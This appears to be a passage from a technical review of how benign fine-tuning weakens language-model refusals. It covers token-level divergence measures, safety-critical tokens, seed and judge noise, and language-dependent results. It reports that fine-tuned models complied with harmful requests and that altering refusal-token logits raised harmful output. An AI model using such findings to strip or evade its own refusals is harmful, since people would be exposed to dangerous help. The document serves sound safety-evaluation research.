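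*DataShield* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It ranks benign training examples by how much they are likely to increase a model's compliance, then fine-tunes models on either the high-risk or the low-risk ones. On harmful prompts from HEx-PHI, the high-risk examples changed the model's next-token probabilities considerably, most of all at the first tokens, while the low-risk examples hardly changed them. In the Dolly dataset, the high-risk examples tended to be brainstorming and open questions with long answers, while classification and information extraction were mostly low-risk. The probability comparison covers only harmful prompts, so the shift at the first tokens might also appear on benign ones.

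### Early peaks outside safety

Training a model to solve math problems can change its next-token predictions most near the start of an answer. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba, compared the pretrained Qwen2.5-32B with versions trained on math problems. It used Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure related to KL divergence that never exceeds 0.69 nats. After reinforcement learning, the pretrained and trained models' predictions were almost identical at more than 83% of positions with one training method and more than 98% with another. The average divergence was still highest near the beginning of an answer, with a smaller rise near the end. Supervised fine-tuning, which most studies of safety loss use, changed predictions at far more positions and also produced a peak at the start.

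Two models' next-token probabilities can differ most at the start of a response, whether or not it is a refusal, because the first tokens set the general approach of the answer and little text precedes them. One would therefore expect the difference to peak early on harmful prompts after many kinds of training, and this peak is informative about safety only in comparison with the peak on benign prompts.

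Bach, Nguyen and colleagues counted the tokens to which the pretrained model assigned a higher probability than the aligned model did. The count fell from about 45 at the first positions of the answer to about 35 later on harmful prompts with an adversarial opening, and from about 30 to about 25 on benign Dolly prompts. However, they compared the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B with the aligned Llama-3-8B, so some of the difference between the models may come from the change of version.

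### Safety-critical tokens

Another approach is to identify which tokens changed. *GradShield* (2026) tracked the most likely first token of three models' answers to harmful prompts while fine-tuning removed their refusals. This token was usually "I" at the beginning and almost always "Sure" by the end. The paper uses the difference between the two tokens' logits (their scores before the model converts them to probabilities) as a quick measure of safety.

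This comparison takes little compute, and it is clear which direction indicates more refusal, but it can mislead. A high probability of "I" doesn't always indicate a refusal, since "I can help with that" also begins with "I". A model that learned from task data to skip pleasantries may also comply without ever saying "Sure". For example, when Cao and colleagues asked a fine-tuned Llama about robbing a bank, its response began with a numbered plan.

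In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) searched the whole vocabulary for safety tokens. They had the aligned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answer harmful questions, scored those answers with both the aligned and the pretrained model, and averaged the difference in each token's probability over all positions. They chose the 50 tokens with the largest differences. The top ten include "I", "'m", "cannot" and "but", along with a comma and "or".

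To see whether these tokens matter, they altered their logits while the model was answering harmful prompts:

| Change at every step | 50 safety tokens | 50 random tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.5% harmful | 33.5% harmful |
| Add 5 to the logits | 0.5% | 35.0% |
| Block the tokens entirely | 41.5% | 34.0% |

Wang and colleagues interpret this as strong dependence on a small set of tokens. The first intervention is powerful, but adding 5 to a token's logit multiplies its odds by about 148, and a model that can hardly avoid "I" and "cannot" may refuse anything or stop making sense. Blocking the tokens is the better test of whether refusals depend on them, and it raised harmful answers by only 8 percentage points. The paper also calls the altered model Qwen2.5-7B, which elsewhere in the paper means the pretrained version. If the experiment did use the pretrained version, it shows little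 about how the aligned model refuses.

In another experiment, they fine-tuned the aligned model on math problems mixed with harmful examples. During training, the model became less safe, and the average probability it gave to the safety tokens on harmful prompts fell. This fits their account, but a model that refuses less will necessarily give less probability to the words used in refusals.

Some of the relevant changes occur after the first few tokens. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning*, compared a fine-tuned model with the original and with a model deliberately trained on harmful data. At each token of the fine-tuning data, they took the fine-tuned model's KL divergence from the original and subtracted its KL divergence from the harmful model. A high result means the fine-tuned model has moved away from the original and toward the harmful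 one. The largest shifts came in the first few tokens, but some came in the middle and near the end. Leaving the first five tokens out of training made the model somewhat safer but noticeably worse at its task.

Their subtraction also deals with a basic limitation of KL and total variation, which measure how far a model has moved but not whether it has become safer or more dangerous. *SAVeR²* (2026) reports high KL divergence throughout answers to safety prompts and low divergence on general ones. The developers wanted this pattern, since they had just given the model extra safety training, but someone checking a fine-tuned model could find it alarming.

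Common refusal words also tend to come early in a response, so a high KL divergence at a word such as "I" may be due to the word or to its position. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) separates the two by taking each frequent token's average KL divergence and subtracting the average for all tokens at the same positions. Suppose that "I" has an average of 2.0 nats and occurs mostly at the first position, where the average over all tokens is 1.9. Then only 0.1 nats is due to "I" itself, and the rest to its position.

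### A model that decides later

The position of the peak depends on how a model organizes its answers. In *SHALLOWDEFEND* (2026), Ma, Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B to answer in three parts. The models first assess the user's intent, then write a one-word decision such as "comply" or "refuse", and then reply. The training rewarded them for deciding correctly at the end of long conversations in which a user gradually works up to a harmful request.

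The trained model and the original model from before this training were given the same three-part instructions. The KL divergence between them was spread over the assessment, peaked around the decision and faded during the reply, rather than being highest at the first tokens. Once the decision was fixed, the two models wrote much the same reply, and forcing the original model to decide "refuse" produced a safe reply every time.

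For the Llama model, the average share of safe answers on five multi-turn tests rose from 66.3% with the instructions alone to 90.4% after training. Its refusals of harmless requests on one test also rose, from 8.0% to 20.4%. A researcher who looked only at the first five tokens would have missed most of the change that made the answers safer. The same could happen with any model that reasons at length before it answers, since the choice to refuse may come hundreds of tokens in.

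### What an average can hide

Many papers reduce all the positions to a single average, which can hide a change in the opening just as an average loss can. Suppose that fine-tuning changes the first of 100 tokens by 3 nats and each of the others by 0.01. The average KL divergence is

$$\frac{3 + 99 \times 0.01}{100} \approx 0.04.$$

A divergence of 3 nats at one token could mean that the probability of "I" has dropped from 99% to about 4.5%, with "Sure" taking its place. In a second model with a divergence of 0.04 nats at every position, a typical change might be a drop in a token's probability from 90% to just under 80%, which would leave it the most likely token. The first model has probably stopped refusing and the second probably hasn't, even though their average divergences are equal.

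Averaging total variation causes the same problem. If the 99 small changes also start from tokens with 90% probability, the average is about 0.06 for the first model, which has lost its refusals, and 0.1 for the second, so the first is closer to the original by this measure.

Longer answers make the problem worse. With 1,000 tokens instead of 100, the first model's average KL falls to 0.013, although its decision hasn't changed.

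### Flips behind unchanged accuracy

The most thorough work on how changes in probabilities affect a model's decisions comes from research on compression, which makes a model smaller and cheaper to run. Developers usually compress a model by rounding its weights to fewer bits (quantization) or setting some of them to zero (pruning). They used to check the result mainly by comparing the model's accuracy before and after.

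Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, showed that comparing accuracy misses many changed answers. Across six quantization schemes and seven question-answering tests, accuracy changed by no more than 2%, but up to 13.6% of the answers changed from right to wrong or wrong to right. That count excludes changes from one wrong answer to another, which would have raised it by 20% to 40% on multiple-choice tests.

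The gains and losses nearly cancel, even though there are more ways to spoil a right answer than to fix a wrong one. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the top margin, the gap in probability between a model's most probable option and its second. On the MMLU knowledge test, Llama2-70b chat's average margin was 0.758 when it answered correctly and 0.434 when it didn't. Small disturbances mostly change answers with small margins, and those answers are more often wrong to begin with. One 4-bit quantization scheme changed 5.0% of this model's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

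If a model answers 600 of 1,000 four-option questions correctly, then at those rates 30 right answers become wrong and 53 wrong answers change. If a third of those 53 land on the correct option, about 18 become right. Accuracy drops by only 1.2 percentage points, although 48 answers have switched between right and wrong. A refusal rate can hide switches between refusing and answering in the same way.

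KL divergence did detect the difference. On MMLU, its rank correlation with the number of flips was 0.981, so higher divergence generally went with more flips. The correlation doesn't show how many flips to expect at a given divergence.

### The exchange rate between divergence and flips

Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, worked out that rate. She made 802 altered copies of 19 open models using nine kinds of change, including several forms of quantization and pruning, the removal of whole layers, and random noise in the weights. She then scored each copy and its original on the same texts and counted a flip at each position where the most likely token changed. Dutta and colleagues used "flip" to mean a changed answer instead.

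The share of top tokens that changed was close to the average total variation. The median ratio between the two was 1.05, and 95% of the copies had ratios between 0.89 and 1.29. So if a compressed model has an average total variation of 0.03, about 3% of its top tokens have probably changed.

A simplified case shows why the ratio might be near 1. Suppose only two tokens are possible at each position, the more likely token's probability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1, and compression raises or lowers it by a small amount *δ*. The total variation is then *δ* at every position. A flip occurs only if the more likely token's probability was below 0.5 + *δ*, which is true of a share 2*δ* of positions, and compression lowered it, which happens half the time. So the share of flips is also *δ*. In real models, the top two tokens are more often close in probability, which produces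 more flips, but tokens outside the top two also account for some of the total variation. Felicio found that these two effects largely cancel.

KL divergence has a more awkward relation to flips. For two tokens with probabilities *p* and 1 − *p*, a small shift of *δ* gives

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \frac{\delta^2}{2p(1-p)}.$$

With *p* = 0.9, a shift of 0.02 gives a KL of about 0.002, and a shift of 0.04 gives about 0.009. Doubling the shift doubles the flips but quadruples the KL, so flips grow roughly with the square root of KL. Felicio found this relationship for all nine kinds of change.

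But the factor in front of the square root ranged from 0.130 to 0.565, depending on the model and the text, so an average KL of 0.01 could mean that 1.3% of tokens had flipped, or 5.7%. The factor varies mainly because reports average KL over the tokens before the square root is applied. The two models in the previous example both have an average KL of 0.04, whose square root is 0.2. Taking the root at each token and then averaging still gives 0.2 for the model with equal changes everywhere, but only 0.12 for the model with one huge change. So the same average KL goes with fewer flips when a few tokens carry most of the divergence. This effect cut the factor to 38% of its value for evenly spread divergence on school math problems, where most tokens are nearly certain, and to 75% on ordinary prose.

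This makes KL values risky to compare between papers. Felicio looked at pairs of copies whose flip rates differed by at least 10%. Ranking by KL put the two copies in the wrong order in 0.2% of cases when both came from the same model and text, and in 10.8% when they came from different models and texts. Total variation got the order wrong in 1.3% of the latter cases.

### Failures on code

Felicio also published predictions before collecting new data, and several failed. The first test used Python programs and eight of the same models. The ratio of flips to total variation stayed between 0.98 and 1.05, as she had predicted. Three predictions about KL did badly. She expected every kind of compression to stay within 5.5% of a common curve, but this failed for all eight models, with one deviation of 43%. Her estimate of the factor in front of the square root was off by more than the 15% she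 had allowed in five of the eight. Pruning spread its divergence more evenly over the code than the other methods did, so it caused more flips than its KL suggested.

Total variation did not meet every prediction in the second test, which used three new models and compression software that people run in practice. Of 38 compressed models, 37 stayed in the expected range, but on code the median ratio fell to 0.91 for Mistral-Nemo and 0.987 for Granite, both below the predicted minimum of 0.99. Total variation is still clearly a better guide than KL. When Felicio used one kind of text to predict flips on another, total variation was typically off by 10% to 16%, and KL by 34% to 53%.

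Neither measure shows how much a flip matters. Felicio compared two ways of pruning Gemma-3-4B that produced the same KL on math problems and nearly the same number of flips. One lowered the model's accuracy by 33.3 percentage points, and the other raised it by 4.8.

### What carries over to fine-tuning

Felicio did not test fine-tuning and warns that her ratio must be checked on fine-tuned models before anyone relies on it. The main difficulty is that fine-tuning pushes particular tokens up or down by design, while compression has no intended direction. When the top tokens were close in probability, compression lowered the most likely token in a median of 50.4% of cases. In the simplified case with two tokens, the ratio of flips to total variation doubles to 2 if every shift goes against the most likely token, and falls to 0 if every shift favours it.

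Fine-tuning can also overturn predictions to which the original model gave high probability. The Qwen Pilot Team found that one of its reinforcement-learning methods changed confident predictions as well as uncertain ones. Refusals are usually confident predictions, so random noise would seldom reverse them, but a few well-aimed updates of the same overall size can.

(Compression isn't entirely random either. Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, found that 8-bit quantization shifted the log-probabilities of texts in nearly the same direction for all eight Llama-2 models they tested, with an average cosine of 0.98. But nobody chose that direction in order to change what the models do.)

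Kishino and colleagues estimated a median KL of 0.40 bits per byte of text between fine-tuned models and the models they came from, and 0.44 between ordinary models and their 8-bit versions. By that estimate, fine-tuning changes a model about as much as routine compression does, so the total amount of change doesn't distinguish the two. Their numbers can't be combined with Felicio's. At about four bytes per token, 0.44 bits per byte is more than 1 nat per token, while she measured a median of 0.0009 nats for 8-bit rounding. They estimated KL from the probabilities of whole texts and she calculated it from the predictions at each token, which is one more reason to report the method along with the number.

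Some of Felicio's results do apply to any two models. If the most likely token changes at some position, the total variation there must be at least half the gap between the original model's top two probabilities. This is because the original top token can lose at most the total variation, and the token that replaces it can gain at most the same amount. In the first table of this section, the original model gives "I" 0.90 and "Sure" 0.05. The gap is 0.85, so the most likely token can't change if the total variation is below 0.425. Model R has a total variation of 0.40, so its most likely token had to stay the same. Model S has a total variation of 0.50, and its most likely token did change.

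A developer can use this as a guarantee only for a single token position after a particular text, and only if the model always picks its most likely token.

For fine-tuned models, it's better to test directly which changed tokens matter. The Qwen Pilot Team let the pretrained model write most of a solution and took a small share of the tokens from the trained model. This recovered the gains from training, and the reverse swap removed them. The same experiment would work for refusals. A researcher could let the original model answer harmful requests, insert the fine-tuned model's token at the one or two positions where the models differ most, and see whether the original then complies.

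### Reporting divergence by position

A useful report keeps the positions separate and puts harmful and benign prompts side by side. For each harmful prompt, it should include two texts, the original model's own refusal and a fixed compliant answer. After a few words of refusal, nearly any model will go on refusing, so only the compliant text shows whether the fine-tuned model still resists once an answer has gone wrong. For benign prompts, the original model's normal answer will do. Here are invented results for one fine-tuned model, with average KL in nats:

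| Prompts and text | Position 1 | Positions 2–5 | Positions 6–50 | Top token changed at position 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with a refusal | 2.1 | 0.3 | 0.02 | 58% |
| Harmful, with a compliant answer | 2.1 | 0.7 | 0.05 | 58% |
| Benign, with a normal answer | 1.9 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 64% |

The first two rows agree at position 1 because no part of the answer comes before it. This is also where researchers usually read a model's internal states for signs of harmfulness. The table shows that the model now starts most of its answers differently. Averaging the first row over all 50 positions would hide this, because the result would be only 0.08 nats. The model also starts benign answers differently, so the change is not specific to harmful requests.

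A flip at position 1 does not show whether the model still refuses. A switch from "I cannot" to "Sorry" counts as a flip, though both typically open a refusal. The report should therefore list the tokens whose probabilities rose and fell the most, and give the combined probability of a set of refusal openings before and after fine-tuning. Openings of several words are better than first tokens for this, since "I can" and "I cannot" both start with "I".

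Averages over prompts can also mislead. If the divergence at position 1 is 0.1 on nine prompts out of ten and 20 on the tenth, the average is the same 2.1 as in the table. A few percentiles, or the share of prompts above a threshold, would show the difference. The report should also give total variation next to KL and state which model comes first in the KL formula.

If a model writes an assessment or a chain of reasoning before it answers, positions should be counted from the decision or from the start of the reply, because token 5 may have nothing to do with refusing. Numerical precision should also be checked, because rounding alone can turn a tie between the top two tokens into a flip. Felicio found that with 16-bit numbers, which most software uses, the top two tokens tied exactly at a median of 1.16% of positions, and at up to 6.21% for some combinations of model and text. Computing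 the final layer in 32-bit precision removes most of these ties.

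## How random seeds, broken answers and automatic judges distort the comparison

Most safety checks of a fine-tuned model compare only how often a judge finds harmful compliance in its answers and the original model's, not the models' token probabilities. Fine-tuning can change these rates, but so can chance, incoherent answers, or a judge that misclassifies one model's answers more often than the other's.

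### Five runs of the same fine-tuning

A number called the random seed determines the random parts of training, such as the order of the examples. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured how much the seed matters. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 on 14,624 instructions from either Dolly or Alpaca, without any safety-related questions. For each of the four combinations of model and dataset, they trained five models that differed only in their seed and tested each one after every pass through the data.

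The test was SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests in 44 categories. It includes a judge, a small language model that labels whether each answer gives the requested help.

Harmful compliance rose substantially in every combination, whatever the seed, but the seed affected how much it rose. In the most extreme case, Llama after four passes through Dolly, the rate was 73% with one seed and 82% with another, a difference of about 40 prompts between two models that a paper would describe identically. If a researcher had trained the worse model normally and the better one with a useless safety method, the method would have seemed to lower the rate by nine percentage points.

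Fraser and colleagues also varied the temperature, which controls how often a model picks a token other than the most likely one. At temperature 0, it always picks the most likely token. The Llama models complied more often on average at 0.7 than at 0, but the ranges across the five seeds overlapped, so a researcher with only one model could have found the opposite. Temperature had no clear effect on Mistral.

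The same model's score varied between runs of the test at a temperature of 0.7, and it generally varied more after fine-tuning. When asked for something cruel to say about Asian students, one fine-tuned Llama model produced a rebuke to the user in one run and xenophobic insults in another.

With a single run of each model, chance can make their compliance rates look either too similar or too different. When responses are compared prompt by prompt, random sampling makes the models look less similar than they are. For example, if a model refuses a prompt 90% of the time, two runs lead to the same decision with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so they differ 18% of the time. Researchers should therefore also compare the original model with itself.

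Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured this variation in four chat models with no further fine-tuning. He gave each model 876 harmful prompts five times at each of four temperatures, and a judge labelled every answer as a refusal, partial help or compliance. At temperature 1, between 12.6% and 23.6% of prompts got more than one label across the five runs, depending on the model. At temperature 0, the range was still 4.9% to 12.0%. Rounding differences on the graphics processors probably caused some of these label changes, and the judge caused others by labelling inconsistently.

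Those percentages count a prompt if any one of five answers differs, so they overstate the disagreement between two single runs. For Llama-3.1 8B at temperature 1, the most common label covered an average of 92.6% of the answers to each prompt, which implies that two runs would disagree on roughly 10% to 15% of prompts. At temperature 0, they would disagree on 2% to 3%. If a fine-tuned model disagrees with the original on 12% of harmful prompts, random variation alone could therefore explain the difference at temperature 1, but almost certainly not at temperature 0.

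The choice of prompts also matters. A separate analysis of the same Llama model across all temperatures counted a prompt as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers had the same label. By that measure, 89% of the copyright-related prompts were unstable, but none of the 15 prompts about self-harm were. Sampling several answers per prompt reduces this noise, but it can't show what a different training seed would have produced, which requires several fine-tuned models.

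### Training a model on its own answers

Fraser and colleagues also asked whether the damage came from the training data or from the procedure, which included compressing the model to 4 bits and adding LoRA weights. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on its own answers to the Dolly and Alpaca questions instead of the original answers, again with five seeds.

Harmful compliance stayed far lower than before, whereas it should have risen about as much if the procedure were to blame. With the Dolly questions, the model became safer after one pass and ended only slightly less safe than it began. Fraser and colleagues conclude that the damage depends on how new the training content is to the model.

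This is good evidence against blaming the mechanics of LoRA, but "new" could mean several things. The datasets' answers differ from the model's own in facts, wording and format, and the experiment changes all three at once. The model's own answers are also easier for it to predict, so training on them probably changes its weights less. They are also likely to start the way the model normally starts an answer, so training on them would leave its usual openings intact.

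The paper also describes both starting models as instruction-tuned, but its footnotes link to the pretrained versions. If the researchers used those versions, harmful compliance may have risen mainly because the models learned to follow instructions at all. A pretrained model could not have learned that from its own answers. Repeating the control with a model that clearly refuses at the start would settle the question.

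### Why a model that writes nonsense can look safe

Fine-tuning can also damage a model so badly that it no longer gives sensible answers to the test. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned chat versions of two Llama and two Qwen models on five datasets. Two of the datasets call for very short answers. ARC has multiple-choice science questions with answers such as "C", and BoolQ has reading questions answered "True" or "False".

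Some models answered safety prompts in the format they had learned during fine-tuning. In one of the 1,840 safety prompts, a user claims to have murdered a friend and asks for help destroying the evidence. After training on BoolQ, Llama-3.1-8B replied "FALSE", which is neither a refusal nor help.

The label for a broken answer such as "FALSE" depends on the judge's criteria. The SORRY-Bench judge is instructed to check whether an answer contains content that directly assists with the request. "FALSE" doesn't, so a judge that follows the instructions will give it the same label as a refusal. If an original model refuses 95 of 100 harmful prompts and its fine-tuned version answers all 100 with "C", the judge would give the two models the same label on 95 prompts. That would greatly overstate their similarity, because the fine-tuned model can no longer hold a conversation.

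This may have happened in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues, 2026), which tested hundreds of small models with SORRY-Bench. Qwen3-0.6B complied with 83.2% of the harmful requests before fine-tuning and 36.5% after training on harmless Hindi examples. It also complied with fewer harmless requests after fine-tuning, and Hawkins and colleagues suspect that it was collapsing, so the drop may not mean that it became safer. When they extended training to five passes through the data, harmful compliance often fell to zero, which they attribute to a loss of capability. High temperatures can have a similar effect. Larsen found the lowest harmful compliance at temperature 1 and suggests that less coherent answers may be less helpful.

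A judge can also make the opposite mistake and flag harmless answers. Vishnubhotla and colleagues mainly used Llama Guard 3, a classifier that flags unsafe content. It labelled "FALSE" as unsafe, along with many one-letter answers from a Qwen model with 4 billion weights trained on ARC. The version of that model that was most accurate on ARC had 48.7% of its responses flagged, compared with 27.0% before fine-tuning. After training on BoolQ, the corresponding rate was 5.2%.

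The guard probably responds unpredictably to a stray letter or word because it wasn't trained to classify such answers. That is much more plausible than the literal reading of these numbers, which is that science questions are dangerous and reading questions make a model safer. When the guard flags these answers as unsafe, the fine-tuned model's safety looks less similar to the original's than it should, although the model has changed drastically in another way.

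Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always reporting the answers' perplexity, which measures how hard they are for another language model to predict. They used GPT-2 for this and found that the guard flagged more answers as perplexity rose. But perplexity won't reveal a fluent answer to the wrong question. Reading twenty answers would reveal most of these failures, as would testing a few harmless prompts that the original model answers well.

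### When compliance rises and harmfulness falls

Even when the answers make sense, a judge of compliance and a judge of harm can show different trends. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used both on models trained on Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary written answers that made incoherent responses less likely. For Llama-3.2-1B, the share of answers that Llama Guard flagged as harmful fell between the first and fifth pass through the training data, while compliance as measured by the SORRY-Bench judge generally rose. The two measures agreed more closely for larger models.

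A model can comply without doing much harm. In an example from Fraser and colleagues, a user asked for insults to use on a mother-in-law who had voted for the other party. A fine-tuned Llama responded with a sentence about the economy being a disaster. The SORRY-Bench judge counted this as compliance, but a separate tool gave it a toxicity score of only 0.04 out of 1. A fine-tuned Mistral wrote a list of insults, which scored 0.90.

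Compliance is the more relevant measure of whether refusals survived. A model that tries to help with a harmful request and does it badly has still stopped refusing, but a harmfulness score can make its refusals look better preserved than they are. Harmfulness is more relevant to how much damage users could do. GPT-4o-mini complied with fewer unsafe requests after fine-tuning through OpenAI's service, which runs its own safety checks. However, it sometimes wrote threats and insults of a kind Fraser and colleagues had not seen from the original.

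The choice of prompts can also reverse the result. After training on math problems, Llama-3.1-8B had a lower harmfulness rate than the original on SORRY-Bench but a higher one on prompts from BeaverTails, another safety dataset. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used the same guard to judge responses to both sets of prompts.

### Judge errors that change with fine-tuning

No judge is perfect, and it's tempting to assume that its errors cancel out when the same judge labels both models. Some algebra shows when they do. Let *h* be the share of a model's answers that are truly harmful, *s* the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and *f* the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. The flagged rate is then

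$$R = sh + f(1-h).$$

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) uses an equivalent formula for the share of answers that a judge marks correct. If *s* and *f* are the same for both models, the difference between their flagged rates is (*s* − *f*) times the true difference. With *s* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.05, a true rise of 10 points is measured as 7.5. Judge errors therefore make the two models look more similar than they are, even when the error rates are the same for both.

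The judge's errors distort the comparison more when their rates change after fine-tuning. Suppose that 5% of answers are harmful both before and after fine-tuning, and that *s* is 0.8 throughout. If the judge mistakenly flags 2% of the original model's harmless answers, the flagged rate is 0.8 × 5% + 2% × 0.95 = 5.9%. If it mistakenly flags 10% of the fine-tuned model's harmless answers, the flagged rate is 13.5%. The fine-tuned model then appears more than twice as harmful as the original, although both give harmful answers equally often. A fall in *f* could also hide a real increase in harmful answers.

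Fiedler found a case where such errors reversed a comparison. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but one judge's verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates increased the false deficit to 33 points. These were two unrelated models answering knowledge questions, so the size of the error doesn't carry over to fine-tuning. But *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used human labels to check answers that an automatic judge had flagged, and found that a safety judge can also become less accurate when it moves from one model's answers to another's.

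### How much of a rise in Korean was real

In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) tested whether this happens after benign fine-tuning. They used LoRA to train Tiny Aya Global, a multilingual chat model with 3.35 billion weights, on 600 harmless instructions, each in English, Korean and Chinese. Then they gave the original and fine-tuned models 291 harmful requests in several languages and had Qwen3Guard, a guard model, label the answers.

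Averaged over three seeds, the guard flagged 5.2% of the Korean answers before fine-tuning and 17.9% afterward, a rise of 12.7 percentage points (95% interval 8.9 to 16.7). It detected no change in English. To find out how much of the Korean rise was real, Nikkumbh and colleagues recruited three native Korean speakers from outside the team, who marked answers from the original model and one of the fine-tuned models without knowing which model each answer came from.

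| Who judged the Korean answers | Rise after fine-tuning, in points | 95% interval | Share of the guard's rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard | 14.1 | 9.6 to 18.9 | |
| Outside reader A | 6.0 | 2.9 to 8.9 | 43% |
| Outside reader B | 10.4 | 4.3 to 16.2 | 74% |
| Outside reader C | 9.6 | 5.2 to 13.9 | 68% |

The guard's rise is 14.1 here instead of 12.7 because this comparison covers only the one seed the readers saw. All three readers confirmed that the fine-tuned model gave more harmful answers, but they estimated a smaller rise than the guard did. So fine-tuning had weakened the model's safety, but the guard overstated the difference between the two models.

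The records also show that the guard's error rate differed between the two models. One author read answers to a random sample of the prompts, again without seeing which model had produced them. Among the answers the author judged safe, the guard had flagged 1 of 97 from the original model and 6 of 89 from the fine-tuned one. In the formula above, *f* therefore rose from about 1% to 7%.

An ordinary accuracy check would not have revealed the problem. The guard had agreed with the researchers' own labels on 24 of 30 Korean answers, meeting their 80% standard. Three other judges they tried had not.

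The human readings also have weaknesses. In two readings, the author found more harmful answers after fine-tuning (5 versus 1 on 94 prompts, and 11 versus 5 on 145), but neither difference was statistically significant by McNemar's test. The outside readers disagreed about what counts as unsafe. On the same 150 prompts, reader B marked 26 of the original model's answers and 52 of the fine-tuned model's as unsafe, while reader C marked 12 and 39.

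Readers may also have been able to tell the models apart even with the names hidden. About 34% of the original model's Korean answers reached the 256-token limit, compared with 8% of the fine-tuned model's, so a reader could learn to recognize the original model's answers by their length. Nikkumbh and colleagues had registered their main hypotheses in advance, but not the reading by B and C.

Nikkumbh and colleagues repeated the experiment on IBM's Granite 4.1 3B, where the guard's unsafe rate for Korean rose from 19.2% to 40.3%. Two readers detected a rise and two did not. On 150 prompts, the author marked 83 of the original model's answers and 84 of the fine-tuned model's as unsafe, which would mean almost no change. They consider the rise in Granite likely but not established.

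### Harmless prompts as a check on the judge

Human readers are slow and expensive, so it helps to have a check that uses only the judge. If the judge flags only harmful content, benign fine-tuning should hardly change how often it flags answers to harmless prompts. An increase suggests that the judge is reacting to something else, such as the fine-tuned model's style.

Nikkumbh and colleagues used 250 prompts from XSTest that sound dangerous but are safe to answer. The guard flagged 5.6% of the Korean answers before fine-tuning and 11.1% afterward, a rise of 5.5 points. They subtracted this from the rise on harmful prompts, much as a medical trial subtracts the improvement in the placebo group:

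$$12.7 - 5.5 = 7.2 \text{ points},$$

with a 95% interval of 2.0 to 12.4. That is 57% of the unadjusted rise, within the range the human readers suggest.

The subtraction assumes that all the extra flags on harmless prompts are mistakes. Nobody read those answers, and a model that refuses less will answer more of these dangerous-sounding prompts, perhaps sometimes with content that deserves a flag. The subtraction also assumes that the guard makes just as many extra mistakes on answers to harmful prompts. It might make more, because even a harmless answer to a harmful prompt is about a dangerous subject.

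The results in English suggest that at least one assumption is wrong. The guard's flags rose by 0.9 points on harmful prompts and 3.7 on harmless ones, so the same subtraction would give −2.8 points and imply that the model had become safer in English. But the share of harmful English prompts that the guard recorded as refused fell by 5.3 points. The subtraction gives a similar result in Chinese, −3.1 points. These estimates are all uncertain, but they are a good reason to treat 7.2 points as a rough correction, not the true amount of harm.

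The check is more informative when the guard flags answers to harmless prompts as often as before. In another experiment, Nikkumbh and colleagues trained the model to summarize news articles in one sentence. The share of answers the guard flagged rose by 4.5 percentage points on harmful Korean prompts but didn't rise on harmless ones. This makes the guard's sensitivity to style a much less convincing explanation for the increase, although no human read those answers.

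### Random changes of the same size

Nikkumbh and colleagues also tested whether any sufficiently large change to the weights would have increased the flagged rate. They built two updates that were each as large as the fine-tuning update in every part of the model that fine-tuning had changed, but pointed in a random direction. The flagged rate in Korean rose by 0.3 points with one and fell by 0.3 with the other, while the fine-tuning update at the same seed raised it by 14.1.

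The size of the change therefore can't explain the rise. A developer who measured only how far the weights had moved would have judged all three models equally similar to the original, and would have greatly underestimated how much the fine-tuned one differed from it.

The random updates don't rule out general damage to the model, however, because they caused hardly any. A judge rated the quality of the original model's ordinary answers at 6.32 on a scale from 1 to 7. The randomly altered models scored 6.34 and 6.37, while the fine-tuned model scored 5.94. A better control would be a random update large enough to lower the quality as much as fine-tuning did.

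Nikkumbh and colleagues tested the model with only a quarter of the fine-tuning update applied. Across three seeds, answer quality didn't detectably fall, but the Korean flagged rate still rose by 4.0 points. After they subtracted the change on harmless prompts, the rise was 3.2 points, with an interval from −0.2 to 6.9. This suggests a loss of safety without general damage, but it isn't conclusive.

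### Results that depend on the test language

Testing only in English would have missed the rise in Korean. Hawkins and colleagues studied this problem on a larger scale, with 357 models based on six small Gemma, Llama and Qwen chat models. They translated 1,000 harmless training examples from English into eight other languages, fine-tuned the models on one language at a time, and tested them on SORRY-Bench in English and in the training language. These are some of the rates of harmful compliance before and after one pass through the data, averaged over three seeds:

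| Model | Training language | Tested in English | Tested in the training language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | Portuguese | 30.2% → 72.0% | 17.7% → 60.3% |
| Gemma-3-1B | Hindi | 30.2% → 76.8% | 16.6% → 42.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Portuguese | 34.5% → 49.5% | 13.2% → 25.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Hindi | 34.5% → 50.5% | 23.0% → 13.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Portuguese | 83.2% → 72.5% | 65.7% → 43.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Hindi | 83.2% → 36.5% | 42.3% → 4.8% |

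The Llama model trained on Hindi became more compliant in English and less compliant in Hindi, so a developer could report either a loss or a gain in safety by choosing the test language. The larger Gemma-3-4B shows more clearly how a comparison can give false reassurance by leaving out the language where the damage appears. It barely changed when trained and tested in English, but after training on Portuguese it complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as the original did.

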